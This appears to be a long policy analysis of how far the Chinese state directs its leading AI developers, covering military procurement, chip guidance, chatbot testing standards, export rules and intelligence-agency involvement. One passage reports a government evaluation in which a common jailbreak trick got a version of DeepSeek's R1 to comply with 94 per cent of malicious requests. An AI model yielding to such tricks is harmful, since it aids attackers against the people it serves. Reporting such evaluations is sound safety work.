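American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told the House committees' inquiry that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support and had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. The Chinese military has also used technology from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic without their help, which does not make them suppliers to the PLA. In 2024 the Jamestown Foundation reported that Chinese researchers had turned Meta's open model, Llama, into a military tool called ChatBIT. The House Select Committee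 on China's *Moolenaar* (2024) described this as China co-opting American AI. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A licence does little to prevent military use of a model. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, as did DeepSeek's licence for the first release of V3 in December 2024. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including military use. The MIT licence is so common that DeepSeek's choice reveals little about its attitude to the army.

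Better evidence of a developer's involvement would be a contract that names it, a version of its model that the public cannot get, or its engineers working at an army site. Military use of a closed model is stronger evidence than use of an open one, because the army could hardly run a copy of, say, Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 on its own servers without Baidu's help. But soldiers can also use a closed model through its public website. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a military university had tested a system with Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu replied that it had no partnership with the university and that the researchers would have used the publicly available version.

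None of this proves that the developers are uninvolved. Installing and maintaining a large model is difficult, so a contractor may well pay the developer for help. The public notices rarely reveal such arrangements.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of firms it classes as Chinese military companies. This is called the Section 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law that requires it. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* gives the Pentagon's reasons for listing each company, usually in a sentence or two.

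| Company | Stated tie to the state | Stated reason for calling it a contributor to military-civil fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None |
| JOUAV, a drone maker | Directly affiliated with MIIT and the PLA | Four reasons, including its ties to the PLA |

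The Pentagon does not allege in the notice that Alibaba or Baidu built a weapon or sold anything to the army. SASAC supervises state-owned enterprises, and neither company is one. MIIT, the industry ministry, licenses internet businesses, so every large Chinese platform must deal with it. It also oversees SASTIND, the defence industry regulator, and several defence universities. An affiliation with MIIT could therefore mean a joint military project or routine regulation, and the Pentagon does not say which. It alleges that Tencent, which it first listed in January 2025, has a tie to the army itself, but the notice gives no details of that tie either.

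A Pentagon spokesperson declined to elaborate. Liao and Bacic (2026) suggest one possible reason in *Why Did the U.S. Label Alibaba as a Chinese Military Company?*, written for the commercial data firm Kharon. In 2015 Alibaba and Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, set up a satellite-positioning company called Qianxun Spatial. Qianxun works with BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS, which the PLA uses for navigation and training. An Alibaba investment vehicle gave up its 50 per cent stake in 2018, but two executives with ties to Alibaba together still held about 45 per cent in March 2026. This is a more concrete military connection than the Pentagon gives, but it concerns satellite positioning, not Alibaba's Qwen models, and Liao and Bacic do not know whether it influenced the decision.

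DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun are not on the list. American lawmakers had asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). However, the list is not a reliable ranking of military ties. Zhipu is not on it, but the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company in January 2025, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

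"Indirectly affiliated" is also a very loose standard. SASAC owns China Mobile, which has a small, non-voting stake in DeepSeek, so the Pentagon might be able to list DeepSeek as a SASAC affiliate.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June in a federal court in California. The company argued that the Pentagon had offered no substantial evidence and had violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. An Alibaba spokesperson told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Alibaba was not a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu also rejected its own listing.

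Companies on the list cannot do business with the Pentagon, and a related rule stops the Pentagon from dealing with any firm that lobbies for them. In October the judge blocked the lobbying rule in Alibaba's case but postponed deciding whether to remove the company from the list, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether Alibaba works for the PLA.

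### What American officials claim

Other American accusations go further than the Pentagon's notice, but the public evidence for them is thin. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence agencies and would probably continue. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the PLA and other defence bodies. Reuters could not verify that number, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Even if the number is right, it does not show that DeepSeek helped willingly, because a contractor can name DeepSeek in a bid without asking the company.

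The House Select Committee on China made a different claim in 2025, that DeepSeek sends American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. This claim concerns what might happen to the data of people who use DeepSeek's own service, and it does not show that DeepSeek builds anything for the army.

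In October 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, and the Chinese government objected, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). A government could reasonably impose such a ban just because the Chinese authorities might one day demand DeepSeek's help, so the ban is not evidence that they already have.

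The accusation against Alibaba is more serious. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military target the United States, partly by giving it customer data and AI services. Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense". The White House did not publish the intelligence behind the memo, so outsiders cannot check it.

The claim about Zhipu is the most detailed. The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but they did not report what the visitors discussed.

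If the visits took place, they are stronger evidence of direct dealings with the military than a purchase notice, because a unit that only wanted Zhipu's published weights could have downloaded them. The visitors may have wanted technical support, a custom model or early access to an unreleased one, or they may have come to hear a sales pitch. The committees' public account gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations and does not indicate whether Zhipu could have refused to meet the visitors.

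### Purchase, cooperation or compulsion?

It is well established that the PLA can get the leading developers' technology. The PLA itself issued the purchase notices, two separate groups of investigators found them, and nobody can stop a contractor from downloading published model weights.

It is also well established that other private companies cooperate willingly with the military, and hundreds have competed for the PLA's AI contracts. Willing cooperation by the nine leading developers is plausible but unproven. Zhipu is the strongest candidate because of the reported visits. Alibaba is another because it sells cloud computing to a huge range of customers, some of which could be military. Its denial that it is a military company does not rule out ordinary sales to the army, of the kind American AI companies make to their own armed forces.

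There is no public evidence that any leading developer has been ordered to do military work or has suffered for refusing it. But compulsion may be hard to distinguish from cooperation in China. A founder who expects trouble for refusing a general's request may agree without being ordered to, and outsiders would see only that the company had accepted a contract.

The PLA therefore appears to be a customer of the AI developers rather than to control them. Open weights help keep it that way, because they give the PLA much of what it wants without requiring any control over the developers. If China's best models became closed, the PLA would have to approach the developers directly, so its use of a model would be much stronger evidence that the developer had cooperated.

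## Who decides which chips they use and which models they release?

China's leading developers still choose their own chips and decide which models to publish, but officials influence more of these decisions than in early 2025. Officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia processors and have reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to register with the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, before publishing certain advanced models or licensing them abroad. Open weights remain legal, and the ministry's draft rules would automatically grant a licence to new open releases.

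### The guidance against Nvidia chips

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened the limits every year after that, according to the newsletter AI Central. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20.

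In mid-2025 Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of these weaker chips too. On 31 July the CAC, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions that could track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. In August Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent companies notices advising against the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had gone further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

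The CAC announced the summons itself, but the evidence for the notices and the September instruction comes from unnamed sources. The security worry has some basis, because a bill before the American Congress, the Chip Security Act, would put tracking technology in exported chips. The advice also serves industrial policy, since a company that avoids Nvidia is likely to buy from Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

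Officials faced a harder choice after December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that customs agents had orders to keep the H200 out and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek reportedly got conditional approval, with conditions set by the NDRC, the economic planning commission. This counts as permission on the ladder of control, because the companies proposed the purchases and the state decided whether to allow them.

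Chinese companies have also kept buying chips that the United States forbids Nvidia to sell them. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news from a Georgetown University project, reports that by mid-2026 large technology firms were increasingly buying the B300, one of Nvidia's best processors, directly. A sharp rise in the price of B300 servers was one reason DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target later that year. Beijing's guidance has therefore not stopped private companies from buying these chips, though it is unclear whether officials approve the purchases or merely tolerate them.

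A developer can also train its models in a data centre outside China, where import guidance has less effect. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference, mentions offshore training as one way Chinese companies have adapted to the American controls, but says the controls still impose measurable costs.

### Domestic chips in state-funded data centres

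The firmest reported rule applies to data centres, regardless of who uses them. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had required new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters again cited unnamed sources, and the government has not published the guidance.

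This rule does not seem to cover data centres that Alibaba or ByteDance fund themselves. In practice, those may still face restrictions, because The Information reported the same month that regulators had stopped ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. It is also unclear what counts as state funding. Read very broadly, the rule could cover DeepSeek's own data centres, since state investors now own about 5 per cent of the company.

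Local governments have used money for the same purpose. Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, and the large platforms complained about the cost. According to a Financial Times report in November 2025, provinces including Gansu and Guizhou responded with subsidies that cut the power bills of some data centres by up to half but excluded those running foreign chips.

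### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The best-known attempt to influence a developer's technical work involved DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success that January, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's for its next model. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, and the launch was delayed.

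DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training, the months-long computation that creates a model. It kept Huawei's chips for inference, running the finished model to answer users. Inference is easier to move to a new chip because a fault spoils one answer rather than weeks of computation.

If the report is right, this is the closest known case to the state directing a developer, since the idea came from officials and concerned the company's central work. But officials encouraged the plan and apparently did not order it, and DeepSeek abandoned it when it failed. DeepSeek also has its own reasons to support Chinese chips, since American controls could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. That August, it said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit Chinese chips that were due out soon.

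### Has the state pooled their computing power?

There is no public sign that the state has pooled chips, which would mean a state body taking charge of several developers' chips and deciding which training runs could use them. The reported H200 approvals went to individual companies, and DeepSeek raised money in 2026 partly to buy its own servers. MOFCOM's draft export rules would also make licensing easy for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, which suggests that the government does not want all the chips in one place.

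In July 2025 Reuters reported that MIIT, the industry ministry, was working with the three state telecommunications companies to connect data centres and sell their unused computing power through a common platform. This network is the closest thing to a national pool of computing power. Local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. Renting out the surplus takes no capacity from Alibaba or DeepSeek, but a working national network would make it easier to ration computing power in an emergency.

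The state has therefore influenced the developers' purchases, sometimes by requiring approval, but it is not known to have taken over anything they own.

### How the CAC tests a chatbot before launch

The 2023 rules that require companies to file public chatbots with the CAC give little detail about the tests a model must pass. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, supplied that detail in standards that the Carnegie Endowment considers burdensome but clearer than the rules. The committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, issued in February 2024, sets numerical pass marks. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

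Under the 2024 document, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. It tests the model or hires a specialist to do so. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer.
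4. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, and officials then try the model themselves before the CAC accepts the filing.

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, and its answers to these must be acceptable.

The CAC's filing requirement gave the state no clear way to stop an open release, because a company that posts weights on a foreign website for programmers to download may not be offering a public service in mainland China. MOFCOM's export rules could let the state block such a release.

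### The talks on keeping the best models at home

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu (Z.ai) and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The NDRC also attended. Reuters attributed this account to three unnamed people in a story carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the three named companies answered Reuters's questions.

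Two of the three sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. Two also said the scope was unsettled and the limits might apply only to future models. Only one described the most severe proposal, to make any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under national security law. The same person said officials had brought up new limits on who could fund AI start-ups.

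China already punishes the theft of trade secrets, with heavier sentences for people who steal them for foreigners. If leaks were treated as a national security offence, an engineer who took files to a rival might face the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, as well as the ordinary police or a lawsuit. Of the ideas reported from the meetings, this one would most involve a security agency in the developers' affairs. The export rules MOFCOM published in October do not mention it.

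Two of Reuters's sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and feared that Washington might use it against China. The talks also came just after the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June.

A Financial Times report on 21 July described a narrower plan. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted that the regulators were consulting chip companies as well as AI developers. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, officials had discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and the transfer abroad of key training data. Foreign customers could still send questions to the models and receive answers through online services, but they would not have the weights, which allow a user to keep, change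 and study a model.

At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed sorting models by risk. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Under the proposal, developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the idea some standing but does not make it government policy.

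By August, Cheung and Wang (2026) had concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, that Beijing was converging on such a scheme. They correctly predicted that the rules would sort models by sensitivity, but the draft that followed was more lenient on open releases than the roundtable had proposed.

### The export rules of October 2026

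On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) is the official text). The public had until 15 November to comment. The ministries had published no final list by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft item by item.

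The draft would restrict the export of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on leading public tests at the time of export.

Under the ranking condition, an unchanged model could be free to export one year and restricted the next, or the reverse. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a model qualifies, and MOFCOM has not named any that do.

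Training data can bring a model of any size under the rules. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security and the economy, and restrict the export of those trained on the less sensitive category of "important data". It would also restrict the export of agents that can break a task into 20 or more steps, run 60 copies at once and use 200 tools. It would ban the export of such agents if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

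The list also covers Chinese chip know-how. Companies would need a licence to export designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, or technology for linking more than 10,000 processors into one cluster.

For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how it reaches foreign users. MOFCOM's published Q&A sets out the main cases.

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
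| Online service, website or app | Not a technology export |
| Light version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Foreigners would thus keep their access to Chinese AI services, as the Financial Times had reported in July. Surprisingly, a developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model's weights openly.

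Lobbying may explain some of this. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who joined the consultations, said that the ministries revised some of the AI items over several months and that many of the companies' concerns influenced the published version. They were speaking to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which had an interest in presenting the rules as reasonable. But their claim is believable, because developers had also won concessions from the CAC in 2023.

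Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American policy, which it describes as sorting countries into friends and rivals. The contrast is fair on the treatment of countries, since MOFCOM says its rules are not aimed at any country. But the draft resembles the export framework that the Biden administration published in January 2025, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for model weights and exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that framework in May 2025.

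### Do Chinese developers still publish open weights?

The developers decide, or at least the rules had not stopped them from doing so as of late October 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found in March that most Chinese AI labs publish their models' weights. By then, programmers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

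One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list. Exporting includes licensing the technology for use abroad, selling the rights to it, and letting a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. When registering, the company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

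DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to the state-affiliated Yuyuan Tantian. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October and said it covered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent and forthcoming models (Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026)). DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, so Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for its registration.

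The registration is closer to giving notice than to getting a licence. On the ladder of control, it lets the state see a release before it happens. Some English coverage makes it sound like a grant of permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the post as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese original says only that they had completed the registration, the open release and the foreign licensing.

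The licensing system could give the state more control over open releases. Officials would have to issue a licence before each open release of a restricted model, even if they normally did so at once. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes automatic licences as something that future open releases "can enjoy", and MOFCOM groups them with other "convenience measures". MOFCOM could withdraw a convenience more easily than a right. If it began to ask questions before issuing licences, developers would need real permission to publish, even with no change to the list of technologies.

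Beijing has good reasons not to restrict open-weight models. Cheung and Wang see its support for them as a response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders say this shortage has left the country about two years behind the United States. Others can run an open model on their own chips, so its developer can gain users around the world without paying for the servers. Releasing a model openly also gives Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. Luong adds that wide use leads programmers to improve the models, which attracts more users.

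These benefits could shrink as Chinese models improve. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) warned that the government's support for open weights might not continue, and doubted whether the companies had found a lasting way to make money from models they gave away. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu already keep some of their models closed, so a move away from open weights would not by itself prove that officials had ordered it.

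### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly using its Claude models to improve their own. The seven were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic alleged that they had passed their customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts and collected the answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

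The accusation caused the companies trouble at home because the requests came from their users. If someone in Shanghai asked Moonshot's Kimi about a medical problem or a work document, the question might have gone to an American company without the user knowing. China restricts the transfer of personal and important data abroad, and the CAC enforces those limits.

The CAC summoned all seven companies and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on people with knowledge of the matter. Regulators also questioned staff at both companies. As of 22 September, the investigation was still open and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. Stan (2026) noted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that neither company had commented publicly.

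The regulator's choice of targets suggests what worried it. By Anthropic's count, the seven companies had about 190 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | No dates given |
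| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | No dates given |

One of The Information's reporters wrote that the CAC focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. This fits the allegation that both companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The CAC does not seem to have been concerned about distillation itself, and if it had cared mainly about volume, it would have started with Alibaba.

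Anthropic competes with these companies and benefits if others distrust them, but it could see the traffic on its own systems. The CAC evidently took the allegation seriously enough to question people. The investigation did not stop DeepSeek from releasing models, if Yuyuan Tantian is right that the company completed its export registration a month later.

### Safety, secrecy or political control?

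Chinese officials say this supervision makes AI safer. MOFCOM's Q&A cites AI that writes and alters malicious software on its own, which could attack power grids or military systems if criminals got hold of it. The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict AI tools that search for software flaws. Critics reply that such controls mainly protect the party's hold on information and the country's industrial secrets.

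The tests a chatbot must pass before launch strongly support the critics' case. The 31 risks in the 2024 document fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, religion, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
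| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, damage to health or reputation |
| Unreliable specialist services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine |

Many of these would appear on a safety list in any country. Tests for racial bias or leaked personal data protect users whatever the government's motives. But none of the 31 covers whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive the people supervising it. The document tells developers to pay attention to such dangers but sets no test questions or pass marks for them.

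A model can therefore do well on the required tests and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers worked for a rival government and ran the downloaded weights without any filters DeepSeek adds to its own chatbot. DeepSeek has since released newer models. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and China's filing process was not designed to detect this kind of weakness.

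The October export rules address dangerous abilities, at least on paper. They are weak as a safety measure because they control where a technology goes but don't limit what a company may build or offer inside China. They also treat open weights leniently, even for the most capable models. Yuyuan Tantian defends this openness on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so open release lets many more people check for risks. Open release does help people find flaws, but a developer cannot repair the copies that others have already downloaded.

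A desire for secrecy better explains other parts of the draft. The restrictions on chip design and on linking large clusters protect know-how that an open model's weights do not reveal. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the controls are meant to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. The same package covers solar panel manufacturing, where China leads the world and rivals want to catch up.

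The CAC's investigation serves users' interest in knowing whether a Chinese chatbot sends their questions to an American company in California, as well as the state's interest in preventing that.

The information companies have to register with MOFCOM is a good indication of the state's priorities so far. The announcement lists the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and the expected price, but not the results of any safety test.

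## Which agencies lead the tightening, and why?

Economic ministries lead most of the measures for which an agency has been named. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the economic planning commission (NDRC) appear most often, followed by the internet regulator (CAC). No report names a security agency as leading any measure, but nobody has said who runs the travel restrictions, where an intelligence agency or the police would be most likely to play a part. Beijing's main aim is probably to keep valuable technology and people in China while its companies continue to sell abroad.

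### Who is behind each measure?

| Measure | Agency named as acting | Type of body | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States, 2025 | None | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Screening of DeepSeek's investors, 2025 | Zhejiang provincial authorities | Local government | Unnamed sources |
| Guidance against Nvidia chips, 2025 | CAC | Regulator and party office | The CAC's notice of one summons; otherwise unnamed sources |
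| Chinese chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | None | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Conditions on DeepSeek's H200 purchase, 2026 | NDRC | Economic | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans on two Manus founders, 2026 | None | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Order to undo the Manus sale, 2026 | NDRC, after MOFCOM opened an inquiry | Economic | Published decision |
| Pressure to drop Cayman parents, 2026 | Securities regulator | Financial regulator | The regulator's own statement |
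| Travel approval, 2026 | None | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Outbound investment regulation, 2026 | State Council; NDRC and MOFCOM run the security reviews | Cabinet and economic | Published text |
| Talks on foreign access to models, 2026 | MOFCOM, with the NDRC | Economic | Unnamed sources |
| Exit and entry regulation, 2026 | State Council; MOFCOM and other departments can impose technology bans | Cabinet and economic | Published text |
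| Investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, 2026 | CAC | Regulator and party office | Unnamed sources |
| Export registration and draft licences, 2026 | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Economic | Published notice |
| Direct stake in DeepSeek, 2026 | National AI Fund | State investment fund | Company register |

Official texts or press reports name an agency for 11 of these 15 measures. MOFCOM is involved in five of them, the NDRC in four and the CAC in two. For six of the 11, an official text, a regulator's statement or the company register confirms which agency acted, so the finding that civilian agencies are prominent does not depend on anonymous sources.

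MOFCOM is new to this role. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy lists the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, then the CAC until late 2022, then the CAC and the NDRC until early 2025. For the period since, it lists only "TBD". MOFCOM's rise partly reflects Beijing's concern about technology going abroad, which the ministry is the obvious choice to control because it already licenses exports. If Beijing had worried mainly about chatbot output, it could have left the CAC in charge.

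Three of the four measures without a named agency restrict people's movements. Security agencies are most likely to be involved in these cases, since the police control the border and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) hunts spies. Both the MSS and the police ministry could also impose a technology ban under the new exit regulation, because they are State Council departments.

### What is the Ministry of State Security doing?

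The most detailed evidence of MSS involvement in AI concerns chips. On 21 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the ministry had run a secret campaign for at least two years to get advanced chips past American export controls. According to a summary of the report (陳, 2026, *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*), a working group that answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies buy or smuggle the chips and gathers intelligence on the semiconductor industry. The newspaper interviewed serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe (Faisal, 2026, *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*), and some of them presumably worked for the MSS's rivals.

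The report came during an American inquiry into Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. Her Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and let Chinese companies use them through data centres abroad. American officials allege that she helped Chinese intelligence spy on Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang. China calls the allegation "pure fabrication". A related New York Times article said that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government money had flowed through companies linked to her family or business associates. But The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) says the research behind that article did not establish whether the Chinese military had used the computing power.

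If this account is right, the MSS is supplying Chinese technology companies rather than managing them. That could give it control over them, because a developer that depended on smuggled chips would find it hard to refuse the agency that obtained them. There is no public evidence that the MSS has used chips in this way, but its interest in the subject is public. In April Chen Yixin wrote in a party journal that China should deepen its struggle against the foreign "blockade", promote AI and master technologies that it cannot buy.

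The ministry also issues public warnings. In June 2026 it cautioned developers about grey-market relay services that give Chinese users access to foreign AI models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It feared that these services would breach privacy and feed an illicit trade in data. Three months later, the CAC investigated when Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed sensitive user data to its Claude models. The sequence suggests that the intelligence agency points out a threat and a civilian regulator deals with the companies, although no source connects the two events.

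Other MSS warnings concern politics. The ministry fears that AI could produce persuasive, human-sounding commentary so cheaply that it would threaten the party's hold on power, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

The MSS could be more involved than the table shows. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who studies Chinese intelligence, told The New York Times that the ministry is skilled at using commercial cover and sometimes does not tell people that they are working for it. So an engineer who tells a reporter about a new travel rule might not know which agency asked for it.

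### The party commissions above the ministries

An order could also start in a party commission and reach a company through MOFCOM. Xi Jinping created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to coordinate ministries, companies and research institutes, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT: Çin'in casusları Nvidia skandalından yıllar önce yapay zeka çiplerini hedef aldı*, the commission outranks the ministries, and its budget and plans are not public. The science ministry serves as the commission's office and was one of the two ministries behind the October export notice. The commission may therefore have influenced the export rules, but this is an inference from the organisation chart.

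The Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, coordinates security policy across the party, the government and the armed forces. None of the reports on the 15 measures mentions it, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't involved, because the commission publishes very little about its work. In June The Cairo Review mentioned rumours that Cai Qi, one of the commission's deputy heads, would join AI talks with the United States. Cai's presence would show how seriously Xi takes the subject, but not that the commission gives orders to companies. Evidence that the commission decided which models DeepSeek could release would make the forecast of a security takeover much stronger.

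### Why is Beijing tightening control?

Beijing may want to stop leaks of technology and talent, which would lead it to control people, company sales and know-how at the border and interfere less with what companies do at home. Most of the table fits this prediction, including the travel approvals and the outbound investment rules. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the authorities also investigated other AI start-ups that had moved overseas to see whether they had broken export control laws. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources on the travel approvals called preventing leaks a key goal but said the restrictions were not necessarily linked to Manus.

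A fear of leaks less easily explains the lenient treatment of open weights, because publishing a model gives it to everybody. But weights do not reveal how a developer trained the model, and the people who know that reportedly need permission to travel.

Beijing may instead be responding to American restrictions and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. If so, its measures should closely follow American moves and concentrate on cyber security. The talks on foreign access to Chinese models fit this explanation well, since they took place around the time of an American order barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models. The founder of 360, a Chinese cyber security company, had said that China needed its own Mythos. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that 360 unveiled two models meant to match Mythos in late June.

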